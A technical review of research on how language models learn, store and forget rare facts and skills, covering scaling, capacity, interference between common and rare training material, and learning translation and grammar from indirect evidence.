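In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) measured how each exposure to a fact affects a model. They resumed pretraining of partly trained OLMo models and inserted passages about fictional things, such as the fortieth government of Mars, into the training data. In one version, the model trained on the same passage ten times, once every 100 steps. In another, each repetition was a paraphrase. After every step, they measured the probability the model assigned to the correct words.

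The probability the model assigned to the fact jumped after each exposure, then sank as the model trained on other text. The share of the gain that remained fell by about the same amount each time the number of training steps doubled. Identical copies produced larger jumps than paraphrases but were forgotten faster, and after 2,000 steps the two had reached a similar level. A model that had trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more from an exposure than one that had trained on 170 billion.

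Chang and colleagues propose a learnability threshold. If exposures to a fact are so far apart that the whole gain from each one fades before the next, the gains never accumulate, and the model does not learn the fact however long training lasts. This is an extrapolation from an experiment in which facts came up every 100 updates. At that rate, a fact would have 4,500 mentions in a run of 450,000 updates, like that of the largest K2-Horizon model, and would hardly be rare. A fact with ten evenly spaced mentions in the same run would come up once every 45,000 updates.

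A simple mathematical model suggests that such a threshold would be gradual. Gao, Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Learning Under Forgetting*, suppose that a fact appears at each step with probability $p$, that each appearance closes a fraction $\eta$ of the gap to full strength, and that every step then erases a fraction $d$ of what the model has stored. The average strength settles at

$$\frac{w^*}{\theta} = \frac{(1-d)\,\eta p}{d + (1-d)\,\eta p}$$

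where $\theta$ is full strength. A fact reaches half strength when $p = d/((1-d)\eta)$. A fact ten times as common reaches 91%, and one ten times rarer reaches 9%. The number of training steps does not appear in the formula, so once the balance is reached, more training at the same frequency adds nothing. The model treats facts as independent and assumes a constant rate of forgetting, whereas in Chang and colleagues' experiments forgetting slowed with time.

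Frequency and forgetting do not fully determine which facts a model can recall. Gottesman and colleagues traced facts from Wikipedia through training and recorded a gain of 8% among facts with 1 to 10 mentions and a loss of 5.2% among facts with more than 1,000. Their models learned the highest percentage of facts in the last 20,000 steps. A model may therefore be more likely to recall a rare fact that appears late, when less training remains to overwrite it.

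### How many facts fit in a model

Even when each fact appears many times in training, a model can store only a limited number of facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this capacity in bits, where one bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. They trained models of up to half a billion parameters on biographies of up to 20 million fictional people. Each person's birth date was drawn from 67,200 possibilities, which takes about 16 bits to specify. Adding gender, birth city, university, major and employer brought the total to 47.6 bits per person. The researchers then calculated from each model's loss how many bits it must have stored.

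The models stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100 exposures. The 2-bit figure held across a wide range of model sizes and designs. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, enough for the attributes of about 290 million such people. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this capacity exceeds the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined.

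These figures are for a model filled to capacity, and they mean that rare facts use that capacity less efficiently. A model with room to spare can learn a single fact from far fewer than 1,000 exposures. Wording also matters. When each person had only one fixed biography, models could memorize it word for word but could use almost none of its facts in other tasks.

Capacity fell much further when only one eighth of the training tokens came from useful biographies and the rest were junk. The table compares each result with the result of training on useful text alone for 100 exposures.

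| Exposures to each useful fact, with junk | Useful knowledge stored, relative to 100 exposures without junk |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1/20 |
| 300 | 1/3 |
| 600 | 1/1.5 |
| 1,000 | 1/1.3 |

Even ten times as many exposures did not quite make up for the junk data. But when Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token in front of every useful biography, similar to a web page's domain name, the loss of stored knowledge at 100 exposures shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The models had learned which source to store facts from. Facts with 100 exposures can therefore be almost absent from one model and fairly well stored in another, depending on the surrounding data.

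### A formula for size and frequency

Size and frequency appear together in a formula from *Predictable Confabulations*. Its researchers asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from energy, with 8.6 million works in the catalogue OpenAlex, to the prevention of school dropout in rural areas, with 32. Software compared each reference with scholarly databases, and a language model judged its relevance. The two scores multiplied together give a quality between 0 and 1. For 16 models of known size, the best fit was

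$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48 \log_{10} P + 0.46 \log_{10} S - 5.19)$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters in billions, $S$ is the number of works on the topic, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the formula gives a quality of about 0.58 on climate change, with 1.2 million works, and 0.15 on rural school dropout.

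The formula explains 60% of the variance, with model size accounting for 42 percentage points and topic for 18. Much of the rest comes from differences between models of the same size. The relation with topic was positive in 37 of the 38 models, but it is only a correlation, and the researchers used the catalogue as a stand-in for training corpora they could not inspect.

The slopes in the middle of the curve give a rough estimate of how much more literature would match the gain from a larger model. Ten times the parameters raised quality by about 0.22 among Llama models, while ten times the literature raised it by about 0.08 across all four model families. Matching the gain from ten times the parameters would therefore take 2.8 tenfold increases in literature, or about 600 times as much. However, the two slopes come from separate fits. The joint formula gives 1.48/0.46, or 3.2 tenfold increases,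 which is about 1,650 times as much literature. Shifting both coefficients by one standard error gives a range of 600 to 5,500 times.

The exchange rate also applies to papers on a topic rather than mentions of a single fact. If mentions of a typical fact grew with the square root of the number of papers, 600 times as many papers would contain only about 25 times as many mentions.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, found a similar relation between model size and accuracy using 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Among 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the logarithm of size explained 91% of the variance in accuracy. The test's design partly explains this fit, because Li discarded questions that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right. Newer models scored no higher than older ones of the same size, as the estimated improvement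 over time was statistically indistinguishable from zero and a tenth of what one would expect from small models' progress on reasoning tests. This is probably because better training can compress a skill but can't reduce the number of bits needed to store an arbitrary fact, such as a founding date.

The strongest models of spring 2026 still could not recall many rare facts. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, had the highest average score in *Predictable Confabulations*, 0.85, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.81 and OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 at 0.76. But DeepSeek's model scored 0.90 on climate change and only 0.43 on rural school dropout. Li reports that even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name the field and one real work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations. In April 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized some researchers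 that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did not, and GPT-5.5 recognized more than Claude Opus 4.7. Developers have since released stronger models, so these results may understate what the best models could recall at the end of 2026.

### Stored but not recalled

A model may answer a question wrongly even though it has stored the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the article's text up to that fact and having it either continue the sentence or answer a question. They then checked whether it could recall the fact by asking four questions without that context, two in the order of the article and two in reverse. For example, a question in the article's order might ask where Oasis played their first show, and a reversed one might ask which band played its first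 show at the Boardwalk club.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could not directly recall a quarter to a third of them. The table shows how this varies with the popularity of the Wikipedia page for Gemini 3 Pro. "Reasoning" means that the model generates intermediate text before it answers.

| Gemini 3 Pro | Least-viewed fifth of facts | Most-viewed fifth of facts |
|---|---|---|
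| Facts stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Stored facts recalled directly | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Stored facts recalled with reasoning | 83.4% | 95.9% |

The model had stored and could directly recall about 60% of the less popular facts and 84% of the popular ones. Storing the less popular facts at the same rate as the popular ones would have raised the 60% to 63%, while recalling the ones it had stored at the same rate would have raised it to 80%. Most of the gap therefore comes from recall.

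The definitions exaggerate the problem of recall somewhat. A fact counts as stored if the model succeeds on either of two tasks, but as recalled only if it succeeds on all four questions. The same definitions apply to popular and unpopular facts, so they are less likely to explain the difference between the two. A more serious limit is that all the facts come from Wikipedia, which developers tend to favour when they assemble a corpus, so even a page with few readers may have many copies in the training data. The results therefore do not apply to a fact from a single obscure web page, which a model may never have stored. They also do not apply to small models, since Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters failed to store 85% of the same facts.

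Reasoning helped models designed for it recover 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and only 5% to 20% of the facts they had not stored. None of the questions needs several steps of logic, so Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mostly helps a model recall facts it has already stored. But in *Predictable Confabulations*, turning on reasoning lowered the quality of references from 0.23 to 0.17 for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 and from 0.29 to 0.21 for the 32-billion version, though it raised the weak score of the 8-billion version. Those models are smaller, and they were listing references rather than answering questions.

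Post-training can also make facts harder to recall. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (Khalil and Mourad, 2026) compares base models with versions trained to follow instructions. The models were tested on facts such as the area of a lake or the city where someone died. The base version of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 0.68, and the instruction-tuned version scored 0.57. In a smaller test on areas, the scores were 0.88 and 0.59, and a gap remained when both versions completed the same unfinished sentence.

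The researchers then checked whether the right answer appeared at least once in 8 to 12 attempts. It did for 95% of questions with the base model and 69% with the tuned one. Khalil and Mourad infer that the tuned model had forgotten facts, but a dozen attempts are too few to tell a lost fact from one that has become improbable. The effect also depends on how developers tune a model, since the previous generation of Gemma, at the same size, lost only 0.08 on areas. A test of a finished chatbot may therefore underestimate what it learned from its training data.

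### Larger models or looking things up

In 2023, increasing model size alone seemed a hopeless way to get models to recall rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues plotted BLOOM's accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents against the logarithm of model size and extended the line. In their introduction, they estimated that competitive accuracy would require one quadrillion parameters. In a later analysis of one set of questions, they estimated more than a quintillion, over a thousand times as many. Because the line is shallow and model size is on a logarithmic scale, a small change in slope can produce such a difference.

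No developer has built a model near that size, yet Gemini 3 Pro could answer questions about most of the little-read Wikipedia facts in Calderon and colleagues' test. The tests differ, but the extrapolation was probably too pessimistic, and one likely reason is that it assumed a straight line. If recall follows an S-shaped curve, as *Predictable Confabulations* proposes, it rises nearly three times as fast at a quality of 0.5 as at 0.1, and a line fitted to weak models misses that acceleration. The paper estimates that a score of 0.90 on rural school dropout would take about 50 trillion parameters, although its published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both figures are far below a quadrillion but at least 20 times the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

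Kandpal and colleagues saw more promise in retrieval, in which a program finds relevant text and gives it to the model with the question. They first gave models the 300 words of Wikipedia around the correct answer. Accuracy improved greatly, and the usual pattern reversed. Like the human annotators, the models now did best on questions with the fewest relevant documents in the training data.

A real system has to find the passage itself. The researchers used BM25, a standard method that ranks passages by the words they share with the question, giving more weight to unusual words. With the three top-ranked Wikipedia passages, the models answered more accurately than they did without retrieval at every fact frequency, and they improved most on rare facts. How often BM25 found the answer still depended slightly on how common the fact was. Retrieval can replace memorization when a single good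 page exists, because the model needs to read that page only once, when it is asked the question. Deleting a page from the training corpus therefore does not keep its contents from a model that can search a copy.

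## Why do larger models learn rare material that smaller models lose?

Small models usually have enough capacity for any single rare fact. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters could store 200 million bits, and a birth date takes about 16. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) argue that small models lose rare material because common material occupies their capacity, and further training on that material erases what they briefly learned from rare examples.

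### A gap that more data cannot close

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, for how loss depends on a model's size and its amount of data. A common form is

$$L(N, D) = L_0 + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $L_0$ is the loss that remains because language is partly unpredictable. The other letters are constants that come from the fit. Unlimited data would remove the last term but leave $A/N^{\alpha}$, so each model size has a floor that more data cannot lower.

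A larger model can get below a smaller model's floor with a limited amount of data. Suppose that $\alpha = \beta$ and that a developer divides a fixed budget of computation between size and data in the best way. The two fractions are then equal, so the larger model's loss is $2A/N_{\text{large}}^{\alpha}$ above $L_0$. No amount of data can bring the smaller model to that level if

$$\frac{N_{\text{large}}}{N_{\text{small}}} > 2^{1/\alpha}$$

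Huang and colleagues give $\alpha$ as 0.46 for Chinchilla, a set of models that Google DeepMind trained in 2022 to study scaling. With that value, the critical ratio is about 4.5. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) use 0.35 in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, which raises the ratio to about 7.

Huang and colleagues treat this argument only as motivation for their experiments. The argument extends a formula from finite training runs to infinite data, where it may not hold. It also concerns average loss, so it cannot show whether the larger model's advantage is concentrated in rare material or spread across all the data.

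### Which features a model keeps

To find out what a smaller model misses, Huang and colleagues designed a mixture of tasks simple enough to solve exactly. In each task, a model receives a list of numbers and must calculate weighted sums of them. The answer depends on several features, which are particular combinations of the input numbers, and some matter more than others. Before it answers, the model must compress every input into $N$ numbers, where $N$ is the model's width. All the tasks have to share this width.

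The researchers prove that the model with the lowest average loss keeps the $N$ features with the highest utility, which they define as

$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k \lambda_{k,j}$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the frequency of task $k$ in training, and $\lambda_{k,j}$ is the importance of the task's $j$-th feature, meaning how much the loss on that task falls when the model represents the feature.

Suppose the importance of the features in each of two tasks falls as $1/j^2$ (1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on). If the rare task makes up 1% of training, its first feature has a utility of 0.01. The common task's ninth feature has a utility of $0.99/81 \approx 0.0122$, and its tenth has $0.99/100 = 0.0099$, so the rare task's first feature ranks tenth overall. A model of width 9 would use all its capacity on the common task, even though that one rare feature accounts for 61% of the rare task's total importance.

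| Rare task's share of training | Width needed for its first feature | Width needed for its first two | Width needed for its first three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| 1% | 10 | 21 | 32 |
| 4% | 5 | 11 | 17 |

Raising the rare task's share from 1% to 4% halves the width that its first feature needs, so more data on a task can partly substitute for a wider model. The substitution is partial because extra data on one task lowers the share of all the others, while extra width makes room for features from any task. How much the extra data reduces the required width also depends on how quickly importance falls. With $1/j^{1.2}$ instead of $1/j^2$, the common task has many more features of moderate importance, and the same fourfold increase in frequency would cut the required width to about a third.

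Longer training at the same frequencies does not change the ranking. Huang and colleagues trained models of various widths on 32 tasks. When they extended some runs from 100,000 steps to a million, the tasks not learned in the shorter runs remained unlearned. When each task had only one feature, a model of width $N$ learned almost exactly the $N$ most common tasks. In another version, where the rarer tasks also needed more features, utility predicted the order of learning, while frequency alone no longer did.

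Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found a similar cutoff in language models. They trained a model of 70 million parameters on web text mixed with biographies of 320,000 fictional people. When biographies made up 20% of the text, each person accounted for less than a millionth of it, and the model recalled almost nothing. This was true even after a run in which each biography appeared about 3,000 times, far more than the 10 to 100 exposures that were enough in Lu and Zhang's experiment. If these biographies contain about as much information as Allen-Zhu and Li's, they total only about 15 million bits, which would have fitted within the model's capacity. Accuracy began to rise steadily only when biographies made up more than 30% of the text.

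Gu and colleagues compare training to packing a knapsack. The lowest loss comes from using each unit of capacity where it reduces loss the most. Additional capacity for web text brings smaller and smaller gains, so at some model size the facts become the better use. This reasoning predicts that the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact is

$$f_{\text{threshold}} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\alpha + 1}}$$

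where $M$ is the model's capacity and $\alpha$ describes how loss on the web text falls with size. In a test with 10,000 biographies of varying frequency, the measured exponent was 1.15, against a prediction of 1.28. At the measured rate, a model ten times as large can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer.

Developers can also get small models over the threshold by including fewer facts and repeating each one more often. A 410-million-parameter model recalled almost nothing from 1.28 million biographies. Deleting half of the biographies while keeping the total amount of biographical text the same raised accuracy to 37%. When 62.5% of the biographies were kept, each one was still too rare, and accuracy was near zero. Because of such cutoffs, small models are a poor guide to whether a rare source of data will help a large one.

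### How common tasks erase rare ones

The utility rule and the knapsack argument describe the best state a model of a given size could reach, but not what happens to a small model after it trains on a rare example. Huang and colleagues attribute the loss of rare material to interference, in which updates from common tasks overwrite what the model learned from rare ones.

Common tasks can change the model only to the extent that it still gets them wrong. In the mixture of tasks described above, the combined gradient $G_F$ of the common tasks obeys

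$$\lVert G_F \rVert \leq 2\sqrt{\lambda_1 \, \delta_F}$$

where $\delta_F$ is the residual, the part of the common tasks that the model does not yet represent, and $\lambda_1$ is the highest utility among their features. If the residual falls to a hundredth of its earlier value, the strongest possible pull falls to a tenth. A wide model can reduce the residual almost to zero, after which common examples barely move it. A narrow model always has some residual left, so every batch of common examples keeps pulling on the same few neurons.

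The smallest possible case has one neuron and two unrelated tasks. An angle $\theta$ describes the neuron's state and is zero when the neuron serves only the common task. A rare example turns the neuron slightly away from zero, and $G$ updates on the common task then turn it back:

$$\theta_G \approx e^{-2\eta G}\,\theta_0$$

With one neuron and a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.01, about 37% of the rare task's gain remains after 50 common updates, and about 0.005% after 500. With two neurons, each can specialize in one task, and the rare task's gain persists. Chang and colleagues found that real language models forget more gradually, so the one-neuron example illustrates the mechanism of interference but not its speed.

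If interference matters, the spacing of rare examples should affect learning even when their overall frequency stays the same. Huang and colleagues tested this by withholding the rare task for between 64 and 1,280 steps, then delivering the missed examples in a single batch. With the longest gap, about 400 of that batch's 512 examples came from the rare task. Narrow models briefly represented the task after each of these batches but lost nearly all of it before the next one. Wide models kept part of the gain and built on it. By the end of training, longer gaps had weakened learning of the rare task at every width, but much more in narrow models.

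The utility rule cannot explain this result, because the frequencies were identical. Forgetting may explain only part of it, because the optimizer (the procedure that turns gradients into parameter changes) limited the size of each step. One batch with 400 rare examples therefore probably moved the model less than many batches with a few each. The decline measured between batches is more direct evidence of forgetting.

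Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, also link forgetting to spare capacity. They trained a small language model on English and Spanish and then trained it further on Spanish alone. To preserve what the model already knew, they had it generate text and penalized changes in its predictions on that text. This nearly eliminated forgetting when the model had spare capacity. But a model already trained almost to its limit could improve at Spanish only by getting worse on what it had learned before.

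Size does not always protect a model from forgetting. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) cites research on models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, in which larger models forgot more severely than smaller ones when trained on a series of new tasks. In that setting the old material may never reappear, while in pretraining a rare task recurs and a model can build on what it has kept. The larger models may also have forgotten more because they had learned more beforehand. The result is therefore compatible with Huang and colleagues' explanation, but it limits how far that explanation applies outside pretraining.

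### Rare tasks in language models

Huang and colleagues next tested their explanation on OLMo language models with about 4 million to 4 billion parameters. They trained the models on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, with examples of two artificial tasks inserted. Each example consisted of three tokens. The first two came from a set of 100 random words, each assigned a hidden number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, the third token indicated whether the first number was smaller than the second. In the modular addition task, the third token was the word for the sum, which started again from zero after 99, so 70 plus 50 gave 20.

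Both tasks have 10,000 possible pairs. The researchers trained on half of them and kept the rest for testing, so a model that only memorized its examples would fail the test. The frequency of task examples ranged from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches. At one example per batch, each training pair appears about ten times in a full run of 50,000 steps.

Larger models learned both tasks at lower frequencies than smaller models could. With 10 to 100 comparison examples per batch, models of different sizes that were equally good at predicting ordinary text were also about equally good at the comparison task, and larger models only learned faster. But at one example per batch, smaller models' loss on the task levelled off while their loss on ordinary text kept improving, and this happened earlier the smaller the model was. Larger models also reached a lower loss on the rare task with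 the same amount of computation, so their advantage did not come only from using more of it.

The spacing of the examples also mattered here. The researchers compared placing one example in every batch with placing 10, 20, 50 or 100 examples together after a correspondingly longer gap. Short gaps made almost no difference, but longer ones left the model with a higher loss on the task.

On modular addition, only the larger models showed grokking, and only when examples were frequent enough. In grokking, a model first fits its training examples and only later, often abruptly, begins to answer new ones correctly. Huang and colleagues infer that memorization can be a step towards learning a rule, because a model that retains individual examples for longer can combine more of them into a general pattern. This gives memorization a broader role than in Feldman's theory, where a memorized example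 helps with others from the same subpopulation. The evidence for this role is mainly that the models memorized examples before they learned the rule. A stronger test would be to prevent a model from memorizing the examples and check whether it still learned the rule.

The researchers also found a single direction in the internal activity of a model that had learned the comparison task, which encoded the order of the 100 words. When they replaced one example's value along that direction with another's, the answer changed 96% of the time in the way the rule predicts. Larger models learned this ordering sooner.

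To measure interference, Huang and colleagues compared gradients from ordinary text with the direction that would most improve the comparison task. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, and looked only at the neurons most involved in the task. For the billion-parameter model, the similarity was almost exactly zero on average and varied by about 0.02, so ordinary text hardly disturbed those neurons in the relevant direction. For the model with 20 million parameters, it averaged 0.10 and varied by 0.09. Taken at face value, the positive average means ordinary text pushed the small model slightly towards the task, so the measurement is better evidence that random disturbances overwhelm the rare signal than that common text steadily opposes it.

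These experiments do not show what happens in the largest models. The biggest OLMo model in the study was about 80 times smaller than the largest K2-Horizon model, and the runs were too short to prove that the smaller models would never have learned the tasks. The larger models in the study were mainly wider, whereas developers also add layers when they build larger models. The artificial tasks were also deliberately unrelated to ordinary text. A real rare skill, such as converting between two obscure units, uses multiplication and other skills that the model practises elsewhere, so it may need less capacity and fewer examples of its own.

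### Skills as discrete units

An earlier explanation predicts the same order of learning without any forgetting. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) suggests that models acquire knowledge and skills in indivisible units, or quanta, each either learned or not. A well-trained model learns the most frequently used quanta first because they reduce loss the most. If the $k$-th quantum is used with a frequency proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, and every quantum takes up $C$ parameters, a model with $N$ parameters learns the first $N/C$ quanta. Its loss above the unavoidable minimum then falls as $N^{-\alpha}$, which matches the form of the scaling law.

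Each quantum also needs a minimum number of examples, $\tau$. In a dataset of $D$ examples, a model can learn only quanta with a frequency of at least $\tau/D$. A model can therefore lack a rare skill because it has too few parameters or because the dataset has too few examples of the skill, and adding parameters does not help in the second case. In Huang and colleagues' account, by contrast, a larger model learns more from each rare example because it retains more of what it learned.

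Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on 500 artificial tasks. Each task was to determine whether three particular digits in a string of zeros and ones contained an odd or even number of ones. Task frequencies followed a power law. As networks grew, they learned individual tasks suddenly, roughly from most to least frequent, while the average loss fell smoothly.

The evidence for the hypothesis from real text was weaker. In the Pythia family of language models, loss dropped sharply at one model size for a few tokens, but fell gradually over several sizes for most. This is consistent with the hypothesis if most predictions use several quanta, though Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything models learn is discrete.

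They also sorted 10,000 tokens into groups that produced similar gradients in the smallest Pythia model, hoping each group would correspond to one skill. One group contained continuations of number sequences. The group sizes roughly followed a power law with an exponent of 1.24. The theory predicted 1.08, and the measurement was uncertain by at least 0.2.

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that such groups often do not correspond to interpretable skills and that the theory treats skills as independent. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory usually underestimates how fast loss falls with the number of training steps. It proposes alternatives, including a "domino" model in which learning one skill triggers learning of the next. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) notes that language models have also learned component tasks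 before the composite tasks that depend on them. A rare skill may therefore appear late because the model has not yet learned its prerequisites, even if it has seen enough examples of the skill.

### Overlapping representations

Another possible explanation is superposition, in which a small model represents rare concepts but cannot distinguish them clearly. A language model represents each concept as a direction in a space with as many dimensions as the model's width. A space with $m$ dimensions can hold only $m$ directions at right angles to one another, but many more that are nearly at right angles. A model can therefore represent more concepts than it has dimensions, but with some noise, because when one concept is active, others that overlap with it seem slightly active too.

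Liu and colleagues studied small artificial networks in which they could control how much the representations overlapped. With weak superposition, a network represented the most common features without overlap and dropped the rest, much as in Huang and colleagues' utility rule. With strong superposition, it represented all of them, and the typical squared overlap between two features was about $1/m$, where $m$ is the network's width. Loss then fell in proportion to $1/m$ for many different frequency distributions. Common features still had an advantage, since roughly the $m^2/2$ most frequent received directions with little overlap, while rarer ones overlapped more. At a width of 1,000, about 500,000 features would have little overlap, compared with 1,000 features in total if each needed its own dimension.

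The researchers then examined four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and measured how much the features overlapped in the output layer, which converts the model's internal activity into a prediction. The average squared overlap fell roughly as $1/m$, and the loss fell as $1/m^{0.91}$ after they subtracted a constant for the unpredictability of language. Weak superposition would predict an exponent near zero, because token frequencies follow Zipf's law with an exponent near 1.

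This is good evidence that models represent tokens in strong superposition. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that measurements of the output layer do not show what limits the loss in the rest of the network. A better test would be to change the model's width or the frequencies of features and check whether the overlaps predict the change in loss.

*Predictable Confabulations* applies the idea to facts. A fact's frequency sets the strength of its signal, the number of available dimensions sets the noise level, and a model recalls the fact if the signal is stronger than the noise. This reasoning motivated the paper's S-shaped recall formula, although the researchers say their data fit that shape but don't rule out others.

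### Where the predictions differ

All these explanations imply that rare material needs a larger model, so we can't choose between them from that finding alone. But their more specific predictions differ. The last column of the table shows how much rarer a fact or skill could be if a model with ten times as many parameters could still learn it.

| Explanation | Rare material in a model that is too small | Wider spacing at the same frequency | Gain from ten times the parameters |
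|---|---|---|---|
| Interference | Learned briefly, then overwritten | Makes learning harder | No general figure |
| Quantization | Never learned | No effect | About 12 times rarer |
| Superposition | Represented, but noisy | No prediction | About 1.6 times rarer in the simplest version |

The spacing experiments favour interference, because neither of the other theories covers what happens between exposures, but they do not rule the others out. A model could learn skills in order of use and also forget the rare ones between examples, and overlapping representations are one way an update for a common concept could damage a rare one.

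The simplest form of superposition doesn't seem to explain the full gain from size. In Liu and colleagues' data, width grows as roughly the 0.4 power of the number of parameters, and the noise falls as the square root of width, so ten times the parameters reduce the noise by a factor of only 1.6. If a fact's signal is proportional to its frequency, a model ten times larger could recall facts only 1.6 times rarer, but Gu and colleagues measured a factor of 14 for biographies. Superposition could still explain that factor if the signal grew much more slowly than frequency, roughly as its sixth root. *Predictable Confabulations* could estimate only combinations of these quantities, so its data can't determine whether superposition explains the gain.

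The quantization model's figure of 12 is close to Gu and colleagues' result, but it depends on how one fits the scaling law. Michaud and colleagues fitted Pythia's loss directly and obtained an exponent of 0.083. Liu and colleagues, whose models included Pythia, first subtracted a constant from the loss, and their result corresponds to an exponent of about 0.36 in the number of parameters. With that exponent, the quantization model would predict a gain of about 23 times. The measured sizes of Michaud and colleagues' groups of tokens are too uncertain to rule out either exponent.

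Gu and colleagues found abrupt transitions using biographies that were about equally frequent and difficult. Facts in a real corpus vary in both, so many abrupt transitions at different model sizes would add up to a smooth curve. A gradual improvement in average recall is therefore compatible with both quantization and superposition.

Testing whether a model has stored a fact it fails to recall gives more direct evidence of whether the knowledge is absent or noisy. In Calderon and colleagues' test, Gemini 3 Pro had stored nearly all the little-read facts but often could not recall them directly, which fits a weak signal. The smallest Gemma 3 model had failed to store most of the facts, which looks more like dropping or overwriting. But a model with a very noisy representation of a fact could fail tests of both recall and storage, so this result does not prove that the small model had kept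 nothing.

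## Which skills can a model pick up from very little direct data?

A model can learn a skill from very few direct examples if it has already learned most of what the skill requires from more common text. If the skill has little in common with the rest of the corpus, like the arithmetic tasks that Huang and colleagues inserted into OLMo's training text, the model needs many direct examples. Most real skills fall between these extremes, and researchers can find out where a skill falls by removing its direct examples and training the model again.

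### Translation from fragments

OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, could translate a little French, although its developers had tried to exclude pages in other languages from its training data. It had learned from fragments of French inside English pages.

In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) looked for translated text in the 780 billion training tokens of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. PaLM's developers had not deliberately included any translation examples. Even so, 1.4% of the training passages combined English with one of 44 other languages, and 0.34% contained at least one sentence together with its translation. Though a tiny share of the corpus, this second group contained more than 30 million translated pairs. The most common languages had over a million pairs each, and even the scarcest had thousands.

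The researchers read 100 of the passages that mixed English and French, and 55 did so for reasons other than translation, such as citing a book by its French title or carrying unrelated text on the same web page. But the real translations were good enough to teach the skill by themselves. A dedicated French-to-English system trained on 3.3 million of the pairs scored 37.3 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. A system trained on the same number of pairs from a standard translation dataset scored 38.1.

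Briakou and colleagues trained smaller versions of PaLM on about 105 billion tokens to measure how much its abilities depended on these passages. They then replaced the examples that contained translations, 0.5% of the total, with other bilingual text. In further runs they removed all bilingual text, and finally all non-English text. The table gives BLEU scores for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English, with no sample translations in the prompt.

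| Training data | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| No translations | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| No bilingual text | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| No text in other languages | 1.1 | 17.3 |

Without the translations, the small model's score fell by 59% and the larger model's by 8%. With five sample translations in the prompt, the losses were closer, at 5.9 points for the small model and 3.0 for the larger one. The larger model had probably learned more about each language from ordinary text in that language, so it relied less on translations to connect them. The result in the last row is the most surprising, but the software that sorted the text made mistakes and must have let some French and German through. The ability was also limited to languages written in the Latin alphabet, which share many words and names with English.

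The model with 8 billion parameters did much worse on scarce languages. On 29 languages with relatively little text, including Amharic and Lao, it scored only 2.6 even with all the data. The full PaLM, with 67 times the parameters and more than seven times the data, scored 30.9 on the same languages and 37.6 on the four common ones. A small model's failure in a scarce language is therefore weak evidence that the corpus contains too little text in that language.

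A badly chosen prompt can also hide a skill. When asked to translate out of English, PaLM often answered in the wrong language. Replacing language names such as "French" in the prompt with native names such as "Français" raised the share of answers in the right language from 69% to 97%, and most of the improvement in translation quality came in languages with less training text. When the prompt included five sample translations, the choice of name made no difference.

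A model that can translate between two languages cannot always recall in one what it learned in the other. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) examines this problem through experiments with fictional companies. A model may handle a scarce language fairly well and still be unable to recall facts in it that it can recall in English.

### Grammar without examples

Linguists distinguish direct evidence for a construction (sentences that use it) from indirect evidence (other sentences from which a learner can infer that it is grammatical). *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) applies this distinction to language models. If researchers delete every sentence that uses a construction from the training data and the model still handles it, the model must have learned it from indirect evidence.

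Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, tested whether language models could learn phrases like "a beautiful five days", which unusually put "a" before a plural noun, without seeing any in training. Their corpus of 100 million words contained 2,448 such phrases, in about 0.02% of its utterances. They removed these phrases, added other text to keep the amount of training constant, and tested the models on 2,027 new phrases that people had rated as clearly acceptable. A model passed an item only if it scored the correct phrase above all four faulty versions, such as "a five beautiful days", so guessing would pass 6.25% of items.

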